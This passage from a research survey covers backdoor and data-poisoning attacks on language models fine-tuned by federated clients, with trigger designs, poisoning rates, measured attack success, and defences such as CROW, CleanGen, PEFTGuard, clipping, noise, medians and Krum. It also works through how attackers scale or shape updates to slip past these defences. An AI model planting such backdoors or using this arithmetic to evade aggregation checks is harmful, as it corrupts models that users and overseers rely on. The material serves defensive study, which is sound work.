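| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | Start | Same choice |
| MTBA | One of the three strings above, chosen at random for each record | Not fixed | Same choice |
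| CTBA | All three strings together | Separate places | Same choice |

In MTBA, each string should activate the backdoor by itself. In CTBA, as *LoRA-Patch* defines it, the backdoor should activate only when all three strings appear together, which would make accidental activation rarer. However, the training data may not enforce this. Li and colleagues describe a mix of fully triggered records and clean ones, so no record contains only "BadMagic" and a normal answer, and training does not discourage the model from responding to that word alone. If the model does respond to it, CTBA is in practice close to BadNets with some extra text.

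The triggers also don't always match the recipes. In two of the three Sleeper examples that Li and colleagues print, the prompt contains "Current year 2023" instead of "Current year: 2024", and their MTBA and CTBA examples shorten the triggers to "2024" and "OpenAI". All of these attacks succeeded, so either the training data varied in the same way or the models responded to near matches of the trigger. Either way, a defender who searched only for the recipes' exact strings could miss some working triggers.

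### How a malicious client adds the poisoned records

A malicious client in a federation can use any of these recipes on its own data. Chen and colleagues describe a client that starts with a clean local dataset and adds poisoned records until they make up a share $\rho$, the client's poisoning rate. The client then trains on the combined data and sends its update to the server.

The client needs no special training method for this. If every record counts equally, the average loss on its local data is

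$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{client}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average losses on the clean and on the poisoned records. Li and colleagues write the attacker's objective as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the backdoor. The two expressions agree, up to a constant factor, when

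$$\lambda=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

so the attacker can set the weight simply by choosing how many records to poison. At $\rho$ = 50%, which each malicious client uses in Chen and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backdoor counts as much as everything else the client trains on. At Yan and colleagues' 1%, $\lambda$ is about 0.01.

The server then averages this update with the others, which reduces the weight of the backdoor loss. If ten clients hold equally large datasets and each takes a single training step before the server averages, the result is the same as one step on all the data combined. With four malicious clients at $\rho$ = 50%, the clean loss has a weight of 0.8 and the backdoor loss 0.2, so $\lambda$ = 0.25. If the malicious clients also multiply their updates by 1.2, as Chen and colleagues have them do, the weights become 0.84 and 0.24, and $\lambda$ rises to about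 0.29. Real clients take many steps between averages and their local models drift apart, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A malicious client has less power than the dishonest trainer in Gu and colleagues' BadNets paper. That trainer sees the whole training set and chooses the weights that the user receives, while the client controls only its own update, and each round starts from a model that the honest clients have also changed. However, the client can send a poisoned update every time the server selects it. The honest clients' clean training also helps keep the model's ordinary answers normal, which the attacker needs.

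Chen and colleagues' definition allows a client to poison all of its records. But if every local record contains the trigger and ends in a refusal, the client's model can fit its data by refusing everything. It has no clean examples from which to learn that the trigger matters, and only the honest clients' updates would counteract the refusals on ordinary requests. Keeping some clean records avoids this and also makes the malicious client's data more like the honest clients'.

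The same poisoned records can also plant the trigger when honest clients unknowingly collect them and train on them. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset or sells annotation work and has no control over the training.

Malicious clients that share a fixed-string recipe all train the same link between trigger and target, even if their other texts differ. With original VPI, they would share only a topic and a slant, because each question has a different answer. The similarity between these clients' updates could therefore depend on the version of the attack, which matters because some of the defences compare updates for similarity.

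## Experiments with one trainer: how well the attacks work and what removes them

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from experiments in which one party holds all the data and trains the model once. That party can read every training example and run any test on the weights. Nobody in a federation has as much access, although a federated server can compare updates from several clients, which a lone trainer cannot do. A method of inspecting examples or weights that fails with full access is unlikely to do better when the defender cannot read the data.

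### VPI with a real topic

Yan and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, so their figures are out of date as a guide to current models. They are still useful because the later benchmark by Li and colleagues used a fixed string as the trigger instead of a topic. For each topic, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 test instructions and rate the sentiment of the model's answers from −5 to +5, and they counted any score below zero as negative. The table gives the share of negative answers for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with 520 poisoned examples, 1% of the training data.

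| Topic | Clean model | Clean model with the virtual prompt in its input | Backdoored model | Teacher model with the virtual prompt in its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The teacher is text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers. The backdoor's rate of 44.5% is at least as high as the teacher's when the prompt explicitly asked for a negative tone. The backdoor also worked better than adding the same request to the clean model's input, probably because a small model follows such requests poorly.

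An ordinary test would not have revealed these attacks. GPT-4 rated the answers to 218 general instructions at 5.0 out of 10 for the model with the Biden backdoor and 5.1 for the clean one. The slant also hardly spread to neighbouring topics. The largest change among 27 such topics was for DeepMind, where the share of negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5% after the attack on OpenAI.

With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. With 52 they reached 40%, and adding more than 520 made no further difference. The code-injection attack, which makes the model add a useless line to Python programs, needed about 260 poisoned examples to have any effect. It was still getting stronger at 520, when 39.6% of programs contained the line, compared with 95.7% for the teacher model when its input asked for the line.

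Larger models were no less vulnerable to attacks that slant their answers. Yan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models of 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and from the smallest to the largest, the share of negative answers rose from 33.0% to 40.5% for Biden and from 16.0% to 28.0% for abortion. Code injection, which they tested only with full fine-tuning, worked less well at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The LoRA figures are more relevant to federated training. At 7 billion parameters they are lower than those in the table, but LoRA is not necessarily the reason, because other training settings may have differed too. The 16.0% for abortion is barely above the 12.5% for a clean LoRA model.

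### Filtering the data by quality

The instructions in VPI data look normal on their own, so Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT read each instruction with its response and score the response's accuracy from 0 to 5. They dropped every record that scored below a threshold, taking both the prompt and the threshold from AlpaGasus, a method for training a better Alpaca on less data.

This can work because the attacker deleted the virtual prompt. The stored response answers "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan. Describe Joe Biden negatively.", but ChatGPT compares it with the first sentence alone, and it is a one-sided answer to that sentence. The method doesn't require knowing the topic or the slant, but it works only if the slant makes the answer noticeably worse.

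Yan and colleagues report each dataset's size and poisoning rate after filtering, which together give a rough estimate of how many of the 520 poisoned records survived. The last column below shows how far GPT-4's quality rating for answers on the topic fell from the clean model to the backdoored one.

| Attack | Poisoned records left | Share of poisoned records left | Drop in answer quality (10-point scale) |
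|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 3 | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 14 | 3% | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, positive | 12 | 2% | 1.0 |
| Abortion, negative | 64 | 12% | 1.0 |
| Abortion, positive | 83 | 16% | 0.7 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 106 | 20% | 0.7 |

The filter also discarded most of the clean data, keeping about 9,200 of 52,002 records. For the negative Biden attack, it removed 97% of the poisoned records and 82% of the clean ones. That loss is acceptable only if the discarded clean records were of poor quality, as AlpaGasus assumes.

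For the positive Biden attack, the filter did no better than chance. It kept a slightly larger share of the poisoned records than of the clean ones, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%. The clean model already gave favourable answers about Biden 82.5% of the time, so a little more praise would hardly look like an error. Filtering still left far fewer poisoned records than before, and Yan and colleagues found a weaker slant after training.

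Yan and colleagues did not test the filter on BadNets records. By the same reasoning, it should give a low score to a stock refusal of a harmless request, because that is a bad answer. But a harmful answer to a harmful request may be accurate, so a filter that scores accuracy could well keep it.

Yan and colleagues also tried to suppress the slant after training by adding to every input a request for accurate and unbiased answers. This had almost no effect on the slanted Alpaca models. In a backdoored GPT-3.5, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

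### BadNets and fixed-string VPI on chat models

The benchmark by Li and colleagues, first published in 2024, covers fixed triggers. The table shows the ASR without and with the trigger for BadNets ("BadMagic") and for fixed-string VPI ("Discussing OpenAI"). All models were fine-tuned with LoRA.

| Model | Attack | Wrong sentiment label | Insult | Refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | BadNets | 56% → 100% | 3% → 65% | 3% → 95% | 35% → 88% |
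| | VPI | 63% → 95% | 2% → 14% | 1% → 99% | 38% → 82% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | BadNets | 57% → 100% | 1% → 74% | 1% → 92% | 9% → 91% |
| | VPI | 58% → 98% | 3% → 82% | 1% → 91% | 12% → 96% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | BadNets | 52% → 100% | 4% → 85% | 0% → 92% | 37% → 87% |
| | VPI | 53% → 95% | 6% → 39% | 1% → 93% | 38% → 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | BadNets | 48% → 100% | 2% → 92% | 0% → 92% | 58% → 90% |
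| | VPI | 49% → 100% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 92% | 62% → 88% |

The refusal attack has the clearest effect. Models refuse almost no prompts before the trigger is added and more than 90% after. Results for the insult attack vary much more. The same VPI recipe succeeded 82% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 14% on the 7-billion-parameter version.

In the jailbreak experiments, Mistral already complied with 84% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Training on the safe responses in the clean half of the data made it more cautious without the trigger, and the trigger brought compliance back to roughly its original level. The attack did make compliance depend on the trigger, but it gave an attacker little that anyone could not already get from the original model.

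BadNets does not always work so well. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve attacks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, its BadNets runs reached an ASR of 51.5% on film reviews with two labels, 27.4% on news articles with four and 7.9% on encyclopaedia entries with fourteen. Random guessing would give 50%, 25% and 7.1% on evenly divided test sets, so the trigger apparently had no effect. The attack labelled VPI in the paper reached between 81.5% and 100% on the same three tasks. On harmful requests BadNets did better, with 44.0% against 14.8% for VPI. Before crediting a defence with stopping BadNets, it therefore makes sense to check that the attack worked in the same study without the defence.

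### CROW and CleanGen

Li and colleagues tested seven defences on these models. Two of the defences, CROW and CleanGen, were designed for generative language models and appear again in later work.

CROW changes the weights of the suspect model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers, the hidden state, into the next. CROW assumes that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and jump about on triggered ones. The defender does not know the trigger and so creates similar jumps artificially:

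1. Take a small set of clean prompts and responses.
2. Add a small disturbance to the numbers that represent each prompt's words, chosen to make the hidden states jump as much as possible.
3. Measure the jumps and fine-tune the model to reduce them, while it also keeps learning to predict the clean responses.

The loss for this fine-tuning has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

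where the second part measures the jumps and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. Li and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 11. The hope is that a model trained to stay smooth under such disturbances will also stay smooth when the real trigger appears.

CleanGen leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model writes. It needs a second model, the reference, which the defender believes to be free of the backdoor. For each token $y_t$ that the suspect model proposes in answer to $x$, CleanGen computes

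$$s_t=\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and replaces the token with one from the reference if the ratio reaches a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 20. Suppose someone asks for a summary, and the backdoored model starts with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.9. If the reference gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 90 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the request is one that the reference would also tend to refuse, with a probability of 0.3 for "Sorry", the ratio is 3 and the word stays. To save time, CleanGen lets the suspect model write a few tokens (four in these tests) before it checks them.

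The table below gives the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first two rows come from the benchmark's main attack results because its defence table mistakenly repeats the undefended rates for wrong sentiment labels as the undefended jailbreak rates.

| Defence | Refusal, BadNets | Refusal, VPI | Jailbreak, BadNets | Jailbreak, VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no trigger | 2.5% | 0.5% | 35.4% | 38.4% |
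| None, with trigger | 94.5% | 99.0% | 87.9% | 81.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 70.1% | 11.2% | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 97.9% | 95.4% | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| Removing half the weights | 22.0% | 29.5% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 21.5% | 21.2% | 82.8% | 85.9% |
| CROW | 11.7% | 2.6% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 0.0% | 44.4% | 35.4% |

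Some of the defences that worked on refusals also harm the model's normal output. Removing half the weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from about 7.7 to 12. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words, and the setting chosen for refusals, 3.0, is so high that normal answers would get worse too. The reported perplexity values do not reflect this damage because perplexity does not depend on how the words are picked.

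Li and colleagues conclude that all the defences are much weaker against jailbreaks, and suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to unlearn than an open-ended range of harmful answers. The table supports the conclusion for CROW and most of the other defences. CleanGen did better than its rates of 44.4% and 35.4% suggest, because they are close to the rates without any trigger. It removed most of the trigger's effect, and the remaining harmful answers came from the model's general tendency to answer harmful requests.

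The seventh defence asked GPT-4 to recognise prompts that contained a trigger. It struggled with the refusal attack.

### Topic triggers against string triggers

That benchmark did not test either defence against a topic trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tests both. The attacker is the company that builds the model, so it can poison as much of the training data as it likes, from 5% to 100%. The victim downloads the model and tries to clean it. The main experiments still use a 2023 model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

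They compared three attacks triggered by a topic with two triggered by words. The topic attacks are VPI, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on slanted answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The word attacks are the composite backdoor attack (CBA), which needs several words in different parts of the prompt, and EmbedX, which first learns an artificial trigger inside the model and then ties real words to it. BadNets is not among the word attacks. The topics were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

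GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13 for negativity and got 46% of questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the attacks that aimed at a negative slant, the table gives averages over topics and poisoning rates.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
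|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% |

On average, CROW did not weaken VPI. In a variant where the slanted text followed a normal answer, CROW lowered the average only from 0.48 to 0.44, and in some settings it made the attack stronger. For example, when all of that variant's training data were poisoned, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CleanGen reduced every attack to about the level of the clean model and left the MMLU score at about 46%.

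Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than word triggers at producing a negative slant, but the table supports this less strongly than it appears to. SFT also has a topic trigger and did no better than the word attacks. DPO scored higher, but some of its models were badly damaged, with MMLU scores around 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four options. As Das and colleagues also mention, VPI's lead may come from its training answers, which GPT-4 wrote, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself.

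The type of trigger also doesn't explain why CROW could not remove VPI, because CROW did remove the SFT slant. In the earlier benchmark, CROW had cut refusals from 99% to under 3% for fixed-string VPI, which uses a prefix and a stock refusal. A good result on that version is evidently weak evidence that a defence works against the original attack.

Attacks that aimed for a positive slant hardly changed the scores. The best of them reached 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model.

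### Inspecting the prompt or the adapter

ONION, a defence from 2021, looks for the trigger in the text. An invented word in the middle of a sentence makes the whole sentence improbable to a language model. ONION measures this with perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

It removes one word at a time, computes the perplexity of the remaining text, and permanently deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity by more than a set amount. In "cf This movie is great", removing "cf" should lower the perplexity sharply, while removing "movie" should raise it.

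This suits BadNets with a trigger such as "BadMagic". It suits fixed-string VPI less well, because "Discussing" and "OpenAI" are ordinary words and removing one of them leaves the other behind. Against topic VPI it has nothing to remove. The name "Joe Biden" is no surprise in a question about his health care plan, and without it the question would make no sense. (The federated test of ONION belongs with the experiments on scattered poisoning.)

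PEFTGuard inspects the LoRA matrices themselves. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, had in mind users who download a LoRA file from a public website and want to know whether it contains a backdoor. The defender doesn't run the language model at all. The method goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune many LoRA adapters on the same base model, some on clean data and some on poisoned data, and label them accordingly.
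2. For each adapter, multiply $B$ and $A$ to get the full change to each weight matrix, and stack these changes for all layers. Multiplying first gives adapters of different ranks the same shape.
3. Train a small neural network to tell the clean stacks from the poisoned ones, and apply it to the unknown adapter.

For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters, with a poisoning rate of 5% in the backdoored ones. The classifier correctly labelled 98.3% to 100% of the adapters held back from training, whether the trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style. The best earlier method that they could apply to instruction tuning got 51%, which is close to chance.

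Of the triggers tested here, the biblical style comes closest to having no fixed string, but an attacker still adds it to the text. None of these tests used a topic as the trigger for slanted answers. Sun and colleagues also report that the classifier recognised attacks absent from its training set, though it always had many labelled adapters to learn from.

### Which of these defences a federation could use

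The clients and the server each have part of what these methods require.

| Defence | What it requires | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filtering | The training examples and a capable model as judge | Lacks the examples | Has its own examples, but may not be free to send them to an outside judge |
| ONION | The text and a language model | Sees prompts only if it also runs the finished model for users | Has its own examples and prompts |
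| CROW | The model's weights and some clean examples | Has the weights, but needs clean examples from elsewhere | Has the weights, and examples that may or may not be clean |
| CleanGen | The suspect model and a clean reference, every time the model answers | Only if it runs the finished model for users | Yes, when it runs the model itself |
| PEFTGuard | The adapter and many labelled adapters for the same base model | Has each client's adapter, unless secure aggregation hides it | Has only the global adapter |

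CleanGen suits LoRA federations fairly well. Das and colleagues consider the second model its main drawback, since both models have to be in memory at once. In a federation that uses LoRA, the original model is already in memory, frozen beneath the adapter, and switching the adapter off provides a reference without a second copy. This would still require extra computation. A more serious problem is that CleanGen may replace words that the federation is training the model to use, such as a hospital's vocabulary. The original model may assign a low probability to those words too, and CleanGen would then replace some of them. The MMLU scores don't capture this problem, because they measure knowledge that the original model already had.

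PEFTGuard needs the same matrices that clients send to the server, but it has only been tested on finished adapters. In federated training, each client starts a round from the current global adapter. Once that adapter contains a backdoor, honest clients also return backdoored adapters, and the classifier might flag every client. The server could instead check the difference between the adapter it sent and the one it received, but the classifier was not trained on such differences.

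If the server uses CROW to clean the global model halfway through training, a malicious client can plant the backdoor again in the next round. Cleaning after the last round avoids this, but it doesn't identify the client responsible.

With one trainer, an attacker cannot multiply an update or respond to a defence, and the trained model is not averaged with any others. The experiments do show how few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Yan and colleagues used 52, which would be 1% of one client's data if ten clients split the Alpaca records equally. Only federated experiments can show whether the backdoor would survive averaging with nine clean updates.

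In a side experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the poisoned share for Biden at 0.5% and added clean, unslanted examples about him. Negative answers fell from 44.5% with no additions to 21.5% with as much clean material as poison, and to 13.0% with twice as much. Honest clients who hold ordinary texts on the attacker's topic might weaken topic VPI in the same way without knowing of the attack, but they are unlikely to hold any clean examples that contain "BadMagic".

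## Why poisoned updates can stand out, and the defences built on this

When a server averages one poisoned update with nine clean ones, most of the backdoor disappears. An attacker can make up for this by sending a larger update, controlling more clients or attacking in every round. These tactics leave traces in the updates, and federated defences either search for those traces or limit how far any unusual update can move the model.

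### How much of the backdoor survives averaging

Suppose a malicious client had trained on clean data only. Let $c_j$ be the update it would have sent, and let $b$ be the difference between that update and the one its poisoned training produced. The poisoned update is then $c_j+b$, a clean part plus a backdoor part, although the server sees only the sum. If $m$ of $N$ equally weighted clients are malicious, share the same $b$ and multiply their updates by $\beta$, FedAvg adds the following to the global model:

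$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i+\sum_{\text{malicious}}\beta\,(c_j+b)\Big)=\text{clean parts}+\frac{m}{N}\,\beta\,b$$

With $\beta$ = 1.2, the value that Chen and colleagues use, one malicious client in ten leaves 0.12$b$ in the model and four leave 0.48$b$. A lone attacker needs $\beta$ = 10 to plant all of $b$ in one round, which is called the model replacement attack. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the scaling factor for this attack as $N/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the server's step size, so with ten clients and $\eta$ = 0.5 the attacker must scale by 20.

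LoRA complicates the sum because the server averages the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately. In the first round, $B$ starts at zero and all clients share the same starting $A$. If four of ten clients are attackers, their change to $B$, multiplied by the shared $A$, has a weight of 0.48 in the combined update. The product of their changes to both matrices has a weight of 0.48², or about 0.23. For a single attacker, these weights are 0.12 and 0.014, so any part of the backdoor that needs both matrices to change together almost vanishes.

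Attackers usually have many rounds. Suppose that in each round the malicious clients train for whatever part of $b$ the global model still lacks, and that honest training undoes none of it. A single attacker reduces the missing part by 12% per round, which leaves 8% missing after 20 rounds. Four attackers reduce it to about the same level in four rounds.

This is too generous to the lone attacker. In Chen and colleagues' runs with one malicious client and no defence, the average ASR across five attacks was only about 10%. One possible reason is that honest training wears the backdoor away. If it removes a fraction $\varphi$ of the planted part in each round while the attackers add a fraction $a$ of the missing part, the planted share settles at

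$$\frac{a}{a+\varphi}$$

With $\varphi$ = 0.1, that is 55% for one attacker ($a$ = 0.12) and 83% for four ($a$ = 0.48). The ASR also may not rise in proportion to the planted share, because a model that always writes its most probable token will not change its answer until the attacker's token becomes more probable than the normal one. An attacker can try to lower $\varphi$. Zhang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin, an attack that changes only parameters honest clients rarely update, so later honest training leaves the backdoor mostly intact.

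### Size, direction and frequency

The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a backdoor part $b$ will often add to it. If $b$ is half as long as the clean part and perpendicular to it, the poisoned update is 12% longer than the clean part alone. If the attacker also multiplies the update by 1.2, it is 34% longer. These increases are a weak signal because the length of honest updates also varies with the client's data and training settings. Scaling by 10 would be obvious, but it may also ruin the model. When Chen and colleagues doubled the malicious updates, the global model degenerated into repeating "2024 2024". Attackers therefore have a reason besides avoiding detection to keep their updates near the normal length.

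Direction describes the pattern of changes in an update regardless of its length. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus this value. Malicious clients that use the same attack all push the model towards the same $b$, so their updates should resemble one another.

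A simple model shows what this implies. Split every clean part into a component $g$, which everybody's clean data teach, and an individual component that reflects the client's own texts. Let $G$ and $B$ be the squared lengths of $g$ and $b$. Let $H$ be the squared length of an honest client's individual component and $H'$ that of a malicious client's. If all the components are perpendicular, the similarities are

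$$\text{two honest clients: }\frac{G}{G+H}\qquad\text{two malicious clients: }\frac{G+B}{G+B+H'}$$

$$\text{one of each: }\frac{G}{\sqrt{(G+H)(G+B+H')}}$$

$H'$ may well be smaller than $H$, because poisoned records may teach the general task without the client's own peculiarities. Two malicious clients are then always more alike than two honest ones. But an honest client can also be more similar to the malicious clients than to the other honest ones. Comparing the formulas shows that this happens when

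$$H>H'+B$$

that is, when the honest clients differ from one another by more than the backdoor and the attackers' own differences put together. Non-IID data make $H$ larger.

The model's assumption that all attackers share one $b$ fits fixed triggers better than topic-based ones. If scattered poisoning reaches every client, $b$ becomes part of $g$ and no client stands out.

Researchers also expect poisoned training to be visible in the frequency domain. A function has mostly low frequencies if its output changes slowly as its input changes. A model that gives the same refusal to every request containing "BadMagic" maps many inputs to one output, while a model tuned on clean instructions maps many inputs to many outputs. Zhao and colleagues cite Fourier analyses in which the many-to-one mapping was weighted more towards low frequencies than the many-to-many mapping.

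In *FreqFed*, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) look for this bias in the weights themselves. They rely on earlier findings that neural networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, and that low-frequency components hold most of the energy (the sum of squares) of a network's weights. They infer that a backdoor should shift energy among those components because it adds an artificial correlation.

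This inference uses "frequency" in two senses. The first finding concerns how a function's output varies with its input, while the second concerns how the values in a weight matrix vary from one row or column to the next, which depends on the order of the neurons. That order is arbitrary in an ordinary hidden layer, because reordering the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the frequencies in the matrices but not the function. Clients in a federation start from the same model and so share one order, which makes their frequencies comparable. Still, a simple function does not have to produce low-frequency weights, and the case for examining the low frequencies is mainly empirical.

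The argument also applies better to attacks that trigger a stock refusal than to jailbreaks or the original form of VPI, because in those attacks the output the attacker wants differs from one request to the next.

### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. The server chooses a bound $S$ and shrinks anything longer:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right)$$

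Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length bound, without changing its direction or excluding any client. It therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker relies on size. Suppose honest updates have length 1, which is also the bound, and $b$ is again half as long as the clean part and perpendicular to it. A single attacker who scales by 10 would plant all of $b$ without clipping, but only 0.09$b$ with it. Four attackers who scale by 1.2 would go from 0.48$b$ to 0.36$b$, which may still be enough. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that uses projected gradient descent to keep its update within the bound during training, so clipping does not shrink it.

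A fixed bound on update length is hard to choose because honest updates become shorter as training goes on, as *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) found on three datasets. If the bound suits the first rounds, an attacker could later send updates much longer than the honest ones. Setting it for the last rounds instead would slow honest learning at the start.

Many defences add random noise after clipping. The idea comes from differential privacy, a guarantee about how much a dataset can affect the result of a random procedure $\mathcal{M}$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one element and any set $R$ of possible results,

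$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2)\in R]+\delta$$

If one dataset is clean and the other poisoned, the inequality limits how much the poison can raise the probability of getting a backdoored model. The limit can be loose, since at $\varepsilon$ = 3 it allows the poison to make a backdoored model up to about 20 times more likely. It gets looser when the datasets differ in more than one element, as clean and poisoned ones usually do.

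Nguyen and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise on each weight to

$$\sigma=\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Noise added to $d$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Chen and colleagues' LoRA updates have 16,777,216 entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 4,096. Their standard differential-privacy run used $\varepsilon$ = 3 and $\delta$ = 10⁻⁶, for which the formula gives $\lambda$ ≈ 1.8. Noise on that scale would be more than 7,000 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows, which helps to explain why their model produced only fragments.

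Adding less noise damages the model less but also hides less of the backdoor. Along any one direction, including $b$, the noise has a typical size of only $\sigma$. If four in ten clients are attackers, their clipped updates can push the model by up to 0.4$S$ along $b$, so the noise needs a $\lambda$ of about 0.4 to match them in a single round. At that level, the noise is about 1,600 times as long as a clipped update. Over many rounds, the attackers keep pushing in the same direction, while the random noise partly cancels out. Noise is therefore much more practical if the server can first remove most of the backdoor by other means.

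### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median replaces the average with a median, separately for each weight $k$:

$$\Delta^{\text{med}}_k=\operatorname{median}(\Delta_{1,k},\dots,\Delta_{N,k})$$

A trimmed mean sorts the $N$ values, discards a fraction $q$ at each end and averages the rest. Both rules assume that malicious values lie at the extremes and that most clients are honest. The trimmed mean also requires the server to trim at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

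In an example with one weight and ten clients, the six honest clients send updates of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.05. The four attackers all send 1.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of honest clients only | 0.05 |
| FedAvg | 0.43 |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | 0.45 |
| Trimmed mean, three values off each end | 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean, four values off each end | 0.30 |
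| Median | 0.30 |

The median stays within the honest range however large the attackers' values become, but four attackers who all send high values move it towards the top of that range. Trimming too few values can do more harm than not trimming, because it discards low honest values while some of the attackers' values remain. Trimming four values at each end leaves only the two middle values, whose average is the median.

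An attacker who knows the rule can avoid the extremes. *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that Zhang and colleagues summarise, assumes that the honest values for each weight follow a normal distribution. It places the malicious values $z$ standard deviations from the honest mean, where $z$ is as large as possible subject to

$$\Phi(z)<\frac{N-\lfloor N/2+1\rfloor}{N-m}$$

and $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. With four attackers in ten, the right-hand side is 4/6 and $z$ is about 0.43. On average, two of the six honest values lie even further out. Together with the four malicious values they form a majority of six, and the median lands on the attackers' value. The attack aims to spoil training in general, but a backdoor attacker could use the same arithmetic to push each weight a small way towards $b$.

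The median also discards changes that few clients make. If only one client's legal texts change a weight, nine of the ten values for that weight are near zero, and so is the median. The median would suppress a lone attacker's trigger for the same reason. Fereidooni and colleagues therefore consider the median and the trimmed mean unsuitable for non-IID data, where honest clients with unusual data hardly affect the final model.

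### Krum and its limit of three in ten

Krum, a rule from 2017, compares whole updates and keeps only one. The server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious. For every client it finds the $N-f-2$ other updates that are closest and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is that set of nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the new global update. Krum thus uses both size and direction, since either can put two updates far apart. It assumes that honest updates lie close to one another and malicious ones lie apart from them.

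The proof of Krum's guarantee requires every neighbour list to contain at least one honest client, so that no score depends on malicious clients alone. A list has $N-f-2$ places and malicious clients can fill up to $f$ of them, which gives

$$N-f-2>f\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N>2f+2$$

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the same condition in *Hammer and Anvil* and therefore use at most eight attackers among 20 clients. With ten clients, the condition limits Krum's guarantee to at most three attackers. Experiments with four malicious clients in ten, such as Chen and colleagues', fall just outside the guarantee, although most clients are still honest.

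If the server sets $f$ = 4 anyway, each list has four places, and a malicious client can fill three of them with its partners. If the four attackers send almost the same update, each attacker's score is little more than its squared distance to one honest client. An honest client whose neighbours are all some way off has a score that adds up four such distances. Fereidooni and colleagues mention this weakness to identical malicious updates.

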